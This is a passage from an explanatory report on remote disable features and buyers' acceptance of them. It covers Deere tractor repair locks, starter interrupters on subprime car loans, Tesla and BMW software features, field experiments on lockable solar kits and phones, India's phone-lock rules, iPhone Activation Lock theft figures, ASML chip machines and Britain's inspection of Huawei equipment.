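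Theft is a stronger argument for restricting the tools, because anyone who can reset an immobiliser may be able to steal a tractor. The order requires Deere to provide this function for repairs, but it also provides for secure logins and a check that the user has permission to see that machine's details. An independent mechanic may also need the owner's consent. Limiting the official software to dealers did not stop thieves with pirated copies, and these checks may not stop them either.

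### Whether farmers left Deere

Some farmers avoided the software by buying older machines. In 2020 the Minneapolis Star Tribune reported bidding wars for tractors about 40 years old. A 1979 John Deere with very little use sold for $61,000. Farmers said they liked being able to repair these tractors themselves, but they also liked paying far less than they would for a new machine. A single sale price cannot show how much buyers would pay to avoid a software lock.

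Even a large study of used tractor prices would have trouble isolating the effect of software locks. Manufacturers introduced more complicated emissions equipment in the 2010s, while their machines were also becoming more dependent on software. A farmer who pays extra for a tractor from 2008 may be avoiding breakdowns in the newer exhaust systems rather than Deere's control over repairs. The best comparison would be between otherwise similar tractors sold with and without the full repair tool.

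In a 2023 survey of 53 farmers in 14 states by US PIRG and the National Farmers Union, 77 percent said they had bought older equipment to avoid the software in newer machines. PIRG also estimated that downtime costs American farmers $3 billion a year. The survey shows that some farmers were unhappy enough to change what they bought, but it is weak evidence of how common this was, because the sample was tiny and both organisations were campaigning for right-to-repair laws.

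Buying an old tractor is also a limited way to leave Deere, because many of the popular old models are John Deeres. Demand for them may help the company by raising the resale value of its machines. Deere had about 53 percent of the American market for large tractors and 60 percent for combines, according to a widely quoted estimate from the early 2020s. Its profit reached a record $10.2 billion in 2023, the year after farmers began to sue. Profit had fallen by about half by 2025, but its competitors' profits also fell as farmers bought less equipment. Deere may have lost some customers, but a mass departure is hard to reconcile with these figures.

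The expert's estimate of the overcharge may explain why most farmers would stay with their brand. The overcharge averages less than $2,000 over more than seven years, which is small compared with the $300,000 price of a combine. A farmer who changed brands might also have to use a more distant dealer and replace equipment designed to work with the old tractor. But the average excludes crops lost while waiting for a repair, which could cost some farmers far more than the repair itself.

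Buyers may not have been able to avoid these problems by choosing another manufacturer. In October 2026 the FTC and the Department of Agriculture opened an industry-wide inquiry into barriers to buying and repairing farm equipment, with public comments due by 7 December. Asianet Newsable's *DE, CNH, CAT, AGCO Stocks Slump* reports that shares in Deere's competitors AGCO and CNH fell further than Deere's own, perhaps because Deere had already settled.

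The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished customers who leave a company from those who stay and complain in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Farmers mostly seem to have stayed and complained, and they had unusual political support. Mondaq's *Right To Repair* notes that the FTC acted against repair restrictions under both Biden and Trump. Ferguson voted against suing Deere in January 2025, but mainly because he thought the lawsuit would disrupt settlement talks.

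### Why farmers asked for tools

The Montana Farmers Union told News From The States that farmers' unions had spent more than a decade asking for the tools to diagnose and repair equipment. Removing every remote function would have taken away features many farmers use, such as wireless updates, tracking and the ability to lock a stolen machine. Emissions rules would also have made it hard to remove limp mode. With the right tool, a farmer can keep these functions and restart the tractor after a repair.

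The FTC accused Deere of restricting competition in repairs, so the natural remedy was to let other people make them. It did not allege that remote locks were themselves unlawful, which it would have needed to show to get an order against them. The farmers' case is therefore good evidence that they resisted a supplier's control over repairs, but much weaker evidence that they feared a kill switch.

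Deere keeps considerable power even when farmers have access to the tools. It writes the software updates, and it licenses the repair tool rather than transferring ownership. Offline repairs will make farmers less dependent on Deere's servers, but the order does not forbid Deere to lock a machine remotely. The order gives owners the means to reset a lock for diagnosis, maintenance or repair, so it might not help a farmer whose working tractor Deere had locked for some other reason, such as to comply with a government order.

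## Complaints, enforcement and surveys on remotely disabled cars

American car buyers with poor credit often have to accept a starter interrupter, a small device between the ignition and the starter motor that lets the lender prevent the engine from starting until the borrower pays. These buyers have had less success than farmers in changing the terms.

### Why borrowers accept starter interrupters

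The first version appeared in the late 1990s and used a small computer in the car that held a payment schedule and a list of codes. The borrower received a code with each payment and had to enter it to keep the car working. Weil explains in *Auto Controllers* that manufacturers added satellite tracking and a wireless modem in the mid-2000s, so a lender could find a car and disable it at any time from a computer or phone. One manufacturer, PassTime, had sold 1.5 million of these devices by 2013.

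The New York Times estimated in 2014 that about 2 million cars had a starter interrupter, a figure that WGBH's *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make the Loan Payment?* (2014) repeats. The newspaper also estimated that lenders used them in about a quarter of subprime car loans (loans to people with poor credit), according to Electronic Design's *Technology comes for the repo man*. Both estimates are now 12 years old.

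Many of these borrowers buy from "buy here, pay here" dealers, who sell older cars and lend the money themselves. *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* (Atta-Krah, 2016) points out that customers who can't get credit elsewhere have little power to refuse a dealer's conditions. Lenders say the device lets them serve people they would otherwise turn away, and that a lockout is cheaper and less embarrassing than repossession.

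The device does not necessarily make the loan cheaper. Sophia Romero, a legal aid lawyer in Nevada, testified that it did not reduce her clients' interest rates. Weil cites a 2012 survey of 1,300 dealers in which nearly 70 percent believed the devices let them sell more valuable cars with less risk. The borrower's main benefit may therefore be getting a car at all, which can matter a great deal to someone who needs one to get to work.

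Atta-Krah objects that the device encourages lenders to ignore whether a borrower can afford the loan. He notes that more than 8.4 percent of subprime car loans from early 2014 were delinquent by November. But that figure does not separate loans with the device from loans without it, whereas field experiments on loan lockouts compare the two.

Some borrowers never agreed to a remote disable device. Erin Hayes of North Carolina discovered hers in 2013, when she forgot a payment and her car would not start after work. The lender re-enabled the car for an hour so that she could pay. Stateline's *States Look at 'Kill Switches' Used to Disable Cars With Late Payments* (2018) reports her story.

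### Cars disabled at the wrong time

The most alarming complaint is that lenders have shut off cars while people were driving them. T. Candice Smith told Nevada legislators in 2013 that her car had shut off on a Las Vegas freeway and the steering had locked. Her lender replied that the device could only prevent a car from starting. Auto Dealer Today, a trade magazine, criticized other publications for reporting her testimony as fact without one verified case of a lender stopping a moving car.

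Both accounts could be partly right. A device that blocks only the starter should not stop a running engine, but it could prevent the engine from restarting after it stalled for another reason. Weil also suggests that a device could be faulty or badly installed. Steering becomes much heavier when an engine stops, so a driver might think the wheel had locked. An inspection of the car soon afterwards might have shown what happened.

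Disabling a parked car can also put its owner in danger. PYMNTS relays the New York Times' account of a mother who could not drive her sick child to hospital because her car had been disabled when she was three days late with a payment. Romero told Stateline that many of her clients' payments fell due when they had little left from their last pay cheque. She said their cars were "off most of the time", and they could not get to work.

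In 2010 Omar Ramirez-Lopez, a 20-year-old who had lost his job at Texas Auto Center, a car dealer in Austin, disabled more than 100 of its customers' cars. Police said he logged in to the dealer's system with a colleague's password. He also made some cars' horns sound repeatedly, and owners had to disconnect their batteries to silence them. Customers missed work and paid for tow trucks. The dealer at first suspected mechanical faults, and the trouble stopped only after it reset its employees' passwords. Police traced the logins to Ramirez-Lopez through his internet connection. Customers' risk of having their cars disabled therefore depended on the dealer's password security as well as on whether they paid on time.

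### The case against USASF

The best evidence of mistakes comes from a lawsuit that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, filed in August 2023 against USASF Servicing. The company collected payments for a chain of buy-here-pay-here dealers in the south-eastern United States. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), its policy was to sound warning beeps for four days after a missed payment and disable the car on the fifth. A borrower who promised to pay was supposed to be exempt.

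USASF broke this policy tens of thousands of times from 2016 onwards. It wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times, including at least 5,200 times when the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. Another 1,500 times, it disabled a car after explicitly promising not to. It also sent more than 71,000 false warnings. The company blamed programming, system and human errors.

The complaint does not give the number of cars that USASF correctly disabled, so it does not establish an error rate. The company's dealers sold one optional loan product to about 64,000 customers between 2017 and 2021, which suggests that at most about one customer in eight had a car wrongly disabled. That is still a high risk for someone who has paid on time.

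In the complaint's other four counts, the CFPB accused USASF of failing to obtain refunds for customers, billing them twice for insurance, misapplying their payments and wrongly repossessing cars. The company filed for bankruptcy 23 days after the lawsuit began and never answered it. The CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC* reports that the court found the company liable on all five counts in August 2024. The allegations were never tested at trial, but according to the complaint, USASF had already admitted the main figures to the CFPB.

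In its final order in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia accepted an expert's estimate that a wrongful disablement typically cost a borrower $500 and a false warning $100 a day. Disablements accounted for about $3.8 million in damages and false warnings for about $21.3 million. The total for warnings was higher because there were so many of them and each lasted about three days on average.

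The court awarded customers $32.6 million and imposed a $10 million penalty, but the company had ceased operations. In May 2025, the CFPB instead set aside $32.6 million for the victims from a fund of penalties collected from companies it sues. The CFPB expected payments to begin in the fiscal year ending in September 2026, up to ten years after the cars were disabled, according to its *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026).

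Borrowers may get less federal help in future. Americans for Financial Reform's *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026) lists cases that the CFPB has abandoned, including one against Credit Acceptance, a large subprime car lender, over hidden loan costs and unaffordable loans. The CFPB withdrew from that case in April 2025, leaving New York's attorney general to continue alone.

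### State rules on warnings and restarts

Stateline counted only half a dozen states with rules on starter interrupters in 2018. The table compares four of them.

| State | Earliest disablement | Warning | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No fixed delay after a missed payment | 5 or 10 days ahead, then at least 48 hours ahead | At least 24 hours |
| Nevada | More than 30 days after payment was due | At least 48 hours ahead | Two periods of 24 hours |
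| New Jersey | After 5 or 10 days in default | At least 72 hours ahead, by two methods | At least 48 hours |
| New York | No delay in the 2018 law | Notice that the lender may disable the car | None in the 2018 law |

The shorter periods in California and New Jersey apply to loans with weekly payments. California's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, covers only buy-here-pay-here dealers. New Jersey also forbids devices that can disable a car while someone is driving it, according to Justia's *Installation of payment assurance device on motor vehicle* (2023). New York requires the least of lenders. *Implications of New York Starter Interrupt Device Law Remain Unclear* (Quinn and Munro, 2018) describes notice as the law's only substantive requirement.

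Nevada's 30-day wait would have prohibited USASF's practice of disabling cars after five days. Auto Remarketing's *New Nevada law greatly impacts GPS & starter interrupt usage* reports that the industry fought the law. But a waiting period does not prevent a lender's software from recording a payment incorrectly. An emergency restart code helps more in that case if it works, because the borrower can use the car before proving the lender wrong.

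The first draft of California's 2012 bill would have banned devices that remotely disable cars, according to Auto Dealer Today, but dealers organised against it. Nevada's bill also began as a ban. Legislators in both states ended up regulating the devices instead, perhaps because a ban might have left some borrowers unable to get loans.

### Paid features at Tesla and BMW

A manufacturer can disable part of a car even when the owner owes nothing. In December 2019 a man whom the website Jalopnik called Alec bought a used Tesla Model S from a dealer. The dealer had bought the car from Tesla at an auction, and its original price sticker included $8,000 of driver-assistance features. Tesla checked the car remotely after the auction and later removed those features. It told Alec that he had not paid for them and offered to sell them to him. After Jalopnik reported the story in February 2020, Tesla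 restored the features and blamed a miscommunication.

A similar dispute arose in 2022 over a Model S that had received a larger battery under a previous owner. Tesla used software to limit the battery to its original capacity, which cut the car's range by about 80 miles, and asked the new owner for $4,500 to restore the range. Tesla backed down after a well-known Tesla hacker publicised the case. Both owners already had their cars, so they could not have avoided the loss by choosing another brand. Publicity helped both of them, but owners whose stories attract less attention cannot rely on it.

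BMW's customers objected to a subscription for heated seats before they had lost anything. In July 2022 news spread that BMW was offering heated front seats by subscription in South Korea for about $18 a month, or about $415 for permanent use. The heating elements were already in the seats, and software kept them off until the driver paid. BMW said customers who had ordered heated seats with the car would not have to pay again, and that the subscription let others, including later owners, add them.

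Someone who used the heating only four months a year would have taken almost six years to spend $415 on monthly payments, so the subscription could have saved some drivers money. BMW nevertheless stopped offering heated seats by subscription in 2023. Pieter Nota, its head of sales, told the magazine Autocar that customers had not taken to the idea. He said they felt they were paying twice, which he considered untrue. BMW continued to sell software features such as driving assistance by subscription.

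BMW's retreat from heated-seat subscriptions is good evidence that customers disliked paying to unlock equipment already in the car, but weaker evidence that they feared remote disablement. It also does not show that they stopped buying BMWs. Many buyers could order heated seats outright, so they could refuse the subscription and still buy the car. BMW's total sales rose in 2023, though carmakers were also recovering from a chip shortage.

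### The "kill switch" in the infrastructure law

The American infrastructure law of November 2021 required the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to mandate that new cars have technology to prevent impaired driving. The system must monitor the driver's performance, measure blood alcohol, or do both. It must work passively, without the driver having to blow into a tube, and be able to "prevent or limit" the car's operation if it detects impairment. The law cites an estimate that such technology could save more than 9,400 lives a year.

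Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, calls this a kill switch and objects that the car would judge and punish its driver. The law does not require remote access for police, the government or the manufacturer, but it does not forbid a remote connection. A system that acted only on its own sensors would resemble a tractor's limp mode more than a starter interrupter.

Errors are a more immediate problem. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so a system that wrongly stopped one sober driver in 10,000 would strand tens of thousands of people daily. NHTSA asked for public comments on the technology in January 2024 and missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Carmakers would have at least two years to comply after a final rule, so there is no sales data yet on how buyers would respond.

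Massie has twice proposed amendments to deny NHTSA the money to carry out the requirement. The House, under Republican control both times, rejected them by 229 votes to 201 in November 2023 and by 268 to 164 in January 2026. Neither amendment would have repealed the law.

### What surveys measure

Opinion on such systems depends heavily on how they are described. In a national survey that Johns Hopkins researchers published in 2023, nearly two-thirds of American adults supported putting technology in all new cars to stop drunk people from driving. Their answers would probably have been different if the question had been about a government kill switch.

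Surveys about subscriptions have a similar weakness. In 2022 Cox Automotive, which sells services to car dealers, surveyed 217 people who planned to buy a new car within two years. Only 25 percent said they would pay a monthly or annual fee to unlock a feature, and 92 percent thought the price of a car should include heated seats. The sample was small, and people who want a feature have an incentive to say that it should cost nothing extra.

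S&P Global Mobility, which sells research to carmakers, surveyed nearly 8,000 people in several countries in 2025 and found that 68 percent would pay for connected services, down from 86 percent the year before. The decline suggests growing resistance to fees, but it does not show whether customers were tired of subscriptions, short of money or worried about control. The Cox and S&P results are not directly comparable, because many people would pay for live traffic information but not for a seat heater they already own.

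People can also dislike a manufacturer's power to remove a feature and still pay for the feature. Tesla reported about 1.1 million active customers for its Full Self-Driving software at the end of 2025, most of whom had bought it outright. They paid for a feature that Tesla had shown it could remove remotely. Unlike a survey respondent, a buyer who objects to remote control may have to give up a preferred car. A better survey would ask people to choose between versions of the same feature at different prices, with and without the manufacturer's power to remove it.

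### Who could refuse

BMW's customers won the clearest victory because they lost little by refusing the subscription, and their refusal left BMW with nothing to gain by continuing it. A subprime borrower who refuses a starter interrupter may not get a car. John Van Alst of the National Consumer Law Center told Stateline that some dealers mislead customers into thinking nobody else would lend to them, so a few borrowers may have had a choice without knowing it.

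Most of the improvements in borrowers' terms therefore came from legislators and regulators, and they differ by state. A borrower in Nevada gets a month's grace, while one in a state without a specific law may depend on the loan contract and general repossession rules. Stronger rules on errors would help borrowers who pay on time, but those who cannot keep up would gain more from a loan they can afford than from a warning or a restart code.

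## Field experiments and theft data on lockouts that buyers accept

Researchers in Uganda measured how many borrowers a remote lock deters by offering people identical loans with and without one. The lock deterred only about one in seven of those who would otherwise have borrowed. Complaints about starter interrupters do not show how many people would have taken the same loan without the device.

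### A solar kit as security for a loan

Fenix International sold small solar kits on credit in Uganda. Its most popular model could charge phones and power lamps and a radio. A customer paid $5 to $10 to take the kit home, then made small payments by mobile phone. If a payment was late, the battery stopped supplying electricity until the customer paid again. Fenix also offered cash loans for school fees to reliable customers who had paid off their kits, on condition that it could lock the kit again if they fell behind on the loan.

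Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, tested how much this condition mattered. In May 2019 they texted 27,081 customers who had paid off their kits, and 3,300 replied that they were interested in a loan. The researchers randomly assigned these people to a control group, which received no offer, or to one of three groups offered loans on the same financial terms. Borrowers would pay a deposit of 50,000 Ugandan shillings (about $13), receive 300,000 (about $81) and repay 3,000 a day for 100 days.

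The three groups differed only in how the lock applied to them. The first group agreed to the lock and was subject to it. The second agreed to it but then learned that Fenix would not use it, and the third never had to agree to it.

| Group | Lock in the offer? | Lock in practice? | Took the loan, among those reached by phone | Repaid in full within 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured | Yes | Yes | 217 of 498 (44%) | 66% |
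| Surprise unsecured | Yes | No | 376 of 821 (46%) | About 52% |
| Unsecured | No | No | 438 of 855 (51%) | 47% |

The lock raised the share of borrowers who repaid in full by 19 percentage points. The surprise group had agreed to a lock but did not face one, so if it repaid better than the unsecured group, the offer must have attracted more reliable borrowers. This selection effect was about 5 points, small enough to be due to chance. The secured group had agreed to the same offer but could actually lose its electricity, and this incentive added about 13 points.

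Some members of the surprise group learned of the change before they had paid the deposit, which makes the comparison less precise. When the researchers included only people who had already paid, the incentive still explained most of the effect. It mattered most for customers who had often fallen behind on payments for the original kit. Fenix physically repossessed fewer than 5 percent of the kits in default, so it had few other ways to pressure borrowers.

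The secured loans lost 3.7 percent a month and the unsecured ones 6.9 percent, a difference of 38 percentage points a year. The published version of the study (Gertler, Green and Wolfram 2024) puts the difference at 49 points. Both kinds of loan lost money partly because the experiment included riskier customers than Fenix normally accepted. Fenix's earlier school-fee loans, which also used the lock, had earned 5.1 percent a month.

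In a typical household with three school-age children, an offer of any of the loans also raised enrolment from 88 to 91 percent and spending on schooling by 26 percent per child. Gertler and colleagues found no sign that families had to sell more possessions or coped worse with emergencies. But the median household in the secured group had no power from its kit on 50 of the first 200 days. This figure somewhat overstates the harm, because a family could choose not to pay on days when it had little use for electricity.

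### What the experiment shows about demand

The seven-point difference in take-up isolates resistance to a remote disable feature unusually well, because the price was the same with and without the lock. The difference would probably be smaller in a real market, where a lender could charge less for a secured loan. A for-profit lender would be unlikely to offer the unsecured loan at all, so most customers would choose between a loan with a lock and no loan. Only 9 percent of surveyed households in the control group got a school-fee loan during the same period.

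The researchers also asked people what they would pay for an extra day of electricity. Those who gave the highest figures were significantly less likely to accept a loan with the lock than one without it, while the others accepted both about equally often. This suggests that people who refused the lock were worried about losing electricity they valued, since anyone who resented the lender's control on principle would presumably have objected however little the electricity was worth to them. The question was hypothetical, so the answers are only a rough guide.

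The experiment can't show how the general public would react, because everyone in it had already bought and paid off a kit with a lock, and people who strongly dislike such locks may never have become Fenix customers. The borrowers also knew exactly what would trigger the lock and how to release it, so their willingness to accept it is weak evidence of how people would react to a switch that a supplier or government could use for reasons of its own.

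### Phones on credit in Mexico

*The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing* (Gertler, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial of lockable phones. In 2018 and 2019, a Mexican lender randomly offered different credit terms to 28,786 people, with the same lock in every offer. A borrower who missed a weekly payment could use the phone for little except emergency calls and paying the lender. Even so, 52 percent accepted an offer, at annual interest rates of 142 to 360 percent.

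Raising total repayments by 10 percent reduced take-up by only about two percentage points on average, and the riskiest customers hardly responded. Most participants had few alternatives, since 79 percent had no credit card. The high take-up therefore shows how much they wanted a phone, but not how they felt about the lock.

The researchers estimated that access to these loans was worth as much to consumers as a 3.4 percent rise in income over two years. This is an upper limit, because it assumes consumers could not have borrowed elsewhere. The lender earned 143 to 201 percent a year. If competition had cut that return to 25 percent, consumers would have gained the equivalent of a 6 percent rise in income. About a quarter of borrowers still had not repaid in full after two years, and their phones would stay locked while they weren't paying.

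Jack, Kremer and others ran a trial in Kenya, discussed by Gertler and colleagues, in which lenders could physically repossess the water tanks they financed. Cutting the down payment from 25 to 4 percent greatly increased the number of buyers but only modestly increased defaults. For people with little cash, the risk of losing a product later may matter less than a large upfront payment.

### Customers who fall behind

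Many solar customers accept the lock and resent it later. CGAP, a financial-inclusion organisation based at the World Bank, reports in *Remote Lockouts* that some customers saw the lock as a sign of distrust. Others asked how they would be compensated, once they had paid, for the days without light. They considered the lock different from prepaid grid electricity because the panel was in their own home and its power was not going to anyone else. The acceptance condition leaves out this resentment at losing control. It had not stopped these customers from buying, though some may not have known beforehand how they would feel.

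CGAP also interviewed 138 households in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Tanzania. A Kenyan wood-carver who had missed two days' payments said he would buy wood before paying for his light, so he could earn money for food and school. He could put off the solar payment more safely than his other expenses. Many customers seem to have made similar choices, since CGAP found they were more willing to go without electricity than the industry had expected.

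*Keeping the Lights On* (2025), a study by the off-grid solar trade association GOGLA, found that 40 percent of customers in Kenya and Uganda struggled to pay for their kits, compared with 20 percent of those who had owned one for three months or less. Sales figures would therefore overstate how well the arrangement suits buyers over time. GOGLA's *Consumer Protection Baseline* (2025) praised companies for their flexible help with repayments but criticised their superficial checks on whether customers could afford the product. The criticism is more persuasive than the praise because GOGLA represents these companies.

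### India's rules on locking phones

Locking a phone can do more harm than locking a lamp, because people use phones to earn money and call for help. Gertler and colleagues note that two of India's largest consumer lenders were already using phone locks by 2023. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had told lenders in 2024 to stop using them but was considering allowing them with the borrower's consent. Srikanth L., a consumer advocate, warned that the locks could cut people off from work, education and banking.

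The Reserve Bank of India's draft rules on phone locks, dated 20 May 2026, would have made lenders wait until a loan was 90 days overdue (Hindustan Times, *RBI tightens rules for banks for disabling/restricting mobile devices*). The final rules, published in August, give borrowers less time. Lenders may restrict non-essential functions after 30 days and apply every restriction in the loan agreement after 60 (Business Today, *Can banks lock your smartphone for missing an EMI?*). The rules take effect on 1 January 2027 (Kumar, 2026, *RBI curbs coercive loan recovery practices*).

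Incoming calls, text messages and emergency calls must always work, and the restrictions must not stop borrowers from doing their jobs. The draft also protected internet access, but Business Today does not list it among the functions that the final rules protect. A delivery driver could hardly work without internet access, so lenders and borrowers may disagree about what the rules allow. Lenders may lock only a device that the loan paid for, so they could not use a phone to secure a loan for school fees.

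A bank that wrongly restricts a phone, or is late in unlocking it, must pay the borrower 250 rupees an hour, up to the amount of the loan. Compensation on a 15,000-rupee loan would reach that limit after 60 hours. This gives banks a reason to check their records before they lock a phone. Such checks might have prevented many of USASF's mistakes with cars.

The Mexican study offers some support for India's waiting period. *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing* estimates that letting borrowers miss some payments before a lock would increase their gains by 5 to 14 percent, although too much leniency would raise prices and deter buyers. It estimates that weaker locks, such as ones that disable only some functions, would leave borrowers worse off because more of them would stop paying and credit would cost more. Protecting a borrower's ability to receive urgent calls may still be worth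 a higher price.

### Phone locks that the owner controls

Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in September 2013, links an iPhone to its owner's account on Apple's servers. A thief can erase the phone, but Apple's servers must then reactivate it before it will work again, and they won't do so without the owner's account password. The owner doesn't have to send a command for the lock to work. Apple still has some power over the lock, because it runs the servers and can unlock a phone for someone who proves they bought it.

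Early resistance came from mobile carriers. WRAL TechWire reported that New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, had criticised them after reports that they had blocked a proposed kill switch. He suggested they might be protecting their profits, and carriers did sell theft insurance. Phone owners seemed much keener. In a 2014 survey of 1,200 smartphone owners by William Duckworth of Creighton University, 99 percent said carriers should let customers disable a stolen phone. Most also thought this option should be free, so the survey does not show how much they valued it.

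In May 2014, Minnesota became the first state to require a kill switch on smartphones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Kill switch' tech cut iPhone thefts by 40 percent in San Francisco*. California passed a stricter law that August. From July 2015, new phones sold there had to prompt owners to turn on the lock during setup, but owners could decline. The law also made officials' use of the lock subject to California's existing limits on government interruption of phone service. Apple had already made Activation Lock the default in September 2014, as PYMNTS reports. Some owners may have kept the lock on only because it was the default, so widespread use is weaker evidence of demand than it seems.

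### Did the locks reduce theft?

Officials announced the first figures in June 2014. iPhone robberies since the lock's introduction had fallen by 38 percent in San Francisco, 24 percent in London and 19 percent in New York, according to MacRumors' *iOS 7's Activation Lock Feature Helping Reduce iPhone Theft* (2014). The following February, officials reported falls of 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York. *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* reports that the number of phones stolen each month in London had halved, which meant about 20,000 fewer victims a year.

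These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the lock. According to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*, all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22 percent over the same period. iPhone thefts fell by 18 percentage points more than that, but thefts of all smartphones fell by only 5 points more. These differences are hard to interpret because the citywide total included phone thefts, so any effect of the lock would have lowered it too.

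Some thieves may also have switched to other phones. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports that thefts of Samsung products rose while iPhone thefts fell. This suggests that the lock deterred thieves, but that the fall in iPhone thefts overstates the public benefit. London's mayor, Boris Johnson, gave police enforcement some of the credit for the fall. He and the other officials who released the figures had campaigned for the lock, so they had a reason to present its results favourably.

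A better study would use the fact that manufacturers introduced locks at different times. Samsung added one to some Galaxy phones in April 2014. If locks deter theft, thefts of those models should have started to fall then, relative to thefts of similar phones that still had no lock. Several years of earlier data would show whether theft of each kind of phone was already rising or falling.

Phone theft has since become a serious problem again in London. The Metropolitan Police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, up from about 64,000 the year before. The officials' claim in 2015 implied that thefts had fallen from roughly 40,000 a year to 20,000, although those figures may not cover the same offences as the recent ones. In October 2025 the police said they had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. Thieves can sell locked phones for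 parts, trick owners into revealing their passwords or snatch phones while they are unlocked. In 2024 Apple responded to the trade in parts by extending Activation Lock to some components, a form of part pairing.

Some thieves have used the lock against owners. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that thieves in American bars watched people type their passcodes, stole their iPhones and changed the account passwords. The owners then could not lock the phones or recover their photographs. Apple later added an optional delay on password changes made away from familiar places.

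### Chip machines in Taiwan

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, apparently accepts a remote disable feature on some of its most valuable equipment, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the smallest parts of a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that both companies had ways to disable them if China invaded Taiwan. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* carries the report. Bangkok Post adds that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely.

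No public document or technical inspection confirms the feature, but the companies might not need it to make the machines useless, because EUV machines require regular maintenance from ASML. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that the company's factories could not operate after an invasion because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

TSMC has much less reason to fear this switch than an air force has to fear one in its jets. If China seized the factories, TSMC would already have lost the machines, like the owner of a stolen phone. Disabling them would mainly hurt the invader, and that prospect might help deter an attack. But the switch could also be used against TSMC in a dispute with the Dutch or American government. TSMC could hardly refuse to buy the machines over this risk, because no other company makes them.

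### Conditions in the accepted cases

| Case | Who holds the switch? | Did the buyer know? | Trigger | How the buyer can undo it | What the buyer gains or pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenix solar kit | The lender | Yes, before borrowing | A late payment | Pay again | A loan that few could get elsewhere |
| Mexican phone | The lender | Yes | A missed payment | Make the payment | Credit, at a very high price |
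| Activation Lock | The owner, through Apple's servers | Usually | Someone erases the phone | Enter the account password | Protection from theft at no extra charge |
| ASML machine | Reportedly ASML and TSMC | Apparently | Reportedly an invasion | Not publicly known | Possible deterrence; no known discount |

The Ugandan experiment supports the acceptance condition most directly, because the people who valued electricity most were the most reluctant to risk losing it. The loans in Uganda and Mexico also fit the prediction that buyers with few alternatives will accept a switch. Lockable phone loans are rare in the United States, and *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing* attributes this to the wide availability of ordinary credit.

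Neither experiment directly tested whether a lower price makes people more willing to accept a lock. Researchers would need to offer the same loan without a lock at one price and with a lock at several lower prices. Activation Lock fits the prediction that buyers object less when they control the lock, but nobody offered iPhone buyers a similar lock that only Apple controlled for comparison.

ASML's machines fit the prediction about rivalry, since buyer and supplier fear the same enemy. A Chinese chipmaker would have far more reason to worry about a disable switch that ASML controls. Yet more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024 came from selling older kinds of machine in China, and no public evidence shows whether it can disable those too.

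## The record of vendors' attempts to reassure buyers

ASML had little need to reassure TSMC about its chip machines, but suppliers with warier customers have had to do more. Some let buyers inspect the product, some promise to resist any order to disable it, and a few give up part of their power to disable it. Britain tried inspection more thoroughly than any other country, examining Huawei's equipment for ten years before banning new purchases of it for 5G.

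### Britain's inspection of Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre chose the products it examined. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the centre had 39 staff, who needed the same clearance as intelligence officers. The board's members came from government, telecom companies and Huawei. Each year, the accountants Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre.

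The inspectors read source code, which programmers write, but a network runs a machine-readable version built from that code. A clean inspection means little unless the two match. To check, the inspectors rebuild the program from the source code and compare the result with the version in use, a test called binary equivalence. Their first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had sent them only part of the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that they had matched eight product builds by the end of 2019, but Huawei still treated each match as a special project for Britain. The inspectors also had to examine each of the five versions of the same 5G base station that four British operators were using.

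The inspectors found that the code was poor, with default passwords, weak encryption and errors that could let an outsider crash the equipment. In 2019 they found flaws so serious that operators had to take emergency measures, and Huawei's fix added a command that switched off some of the product's protections. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects, and knew of no attack in Britain that had used them.

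In 2016 the HCSEC Oversight Board considered the risks sufficiently mitigated. By 2018 it could provide "only limited assurance", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. It repeated that judgement in 2020 because it had no evidence that Huawei's engineering would improve permanently. It could offer limited assurance only because the inspectors knew the faults well enough to tell Huawei what to fix. The inspectors had not found a kill switch, but they could not vouch for the software because it was too disorderly.

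American sanctions then threatened the inspections. HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the US entity list, so the rules of May 2020 appeared to forbid Huawei from sending HCSEC affected equipment and designs. The NCSC concluded that Britain's strategy for managing Huawei would not be viable while the rules applied. Huawei offered to set aside enough equipment to supply two British operators for five years, but a stockpile would not make its redesigned products easier to check. In November 2020, after Britain had announced the ban, HCSEC moved to a separate company outside the sanctions.

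Inspection probably helped Huawei keep its British customers for a decade, because it let officials manage a risk they had recognised from the start. The British subsidiary's turnover then fell from £1.26 billion in 2019 to £188.2 million in 2024, according to City AM's *Huawei issues UK sales warning as restrictions hit hard*. The American sanctions account for some of that 85 percent fall. The government has since closed the oversight board, although Huawei equipment remains in British networks, as TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports.

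### Kaspersky's transparency centres

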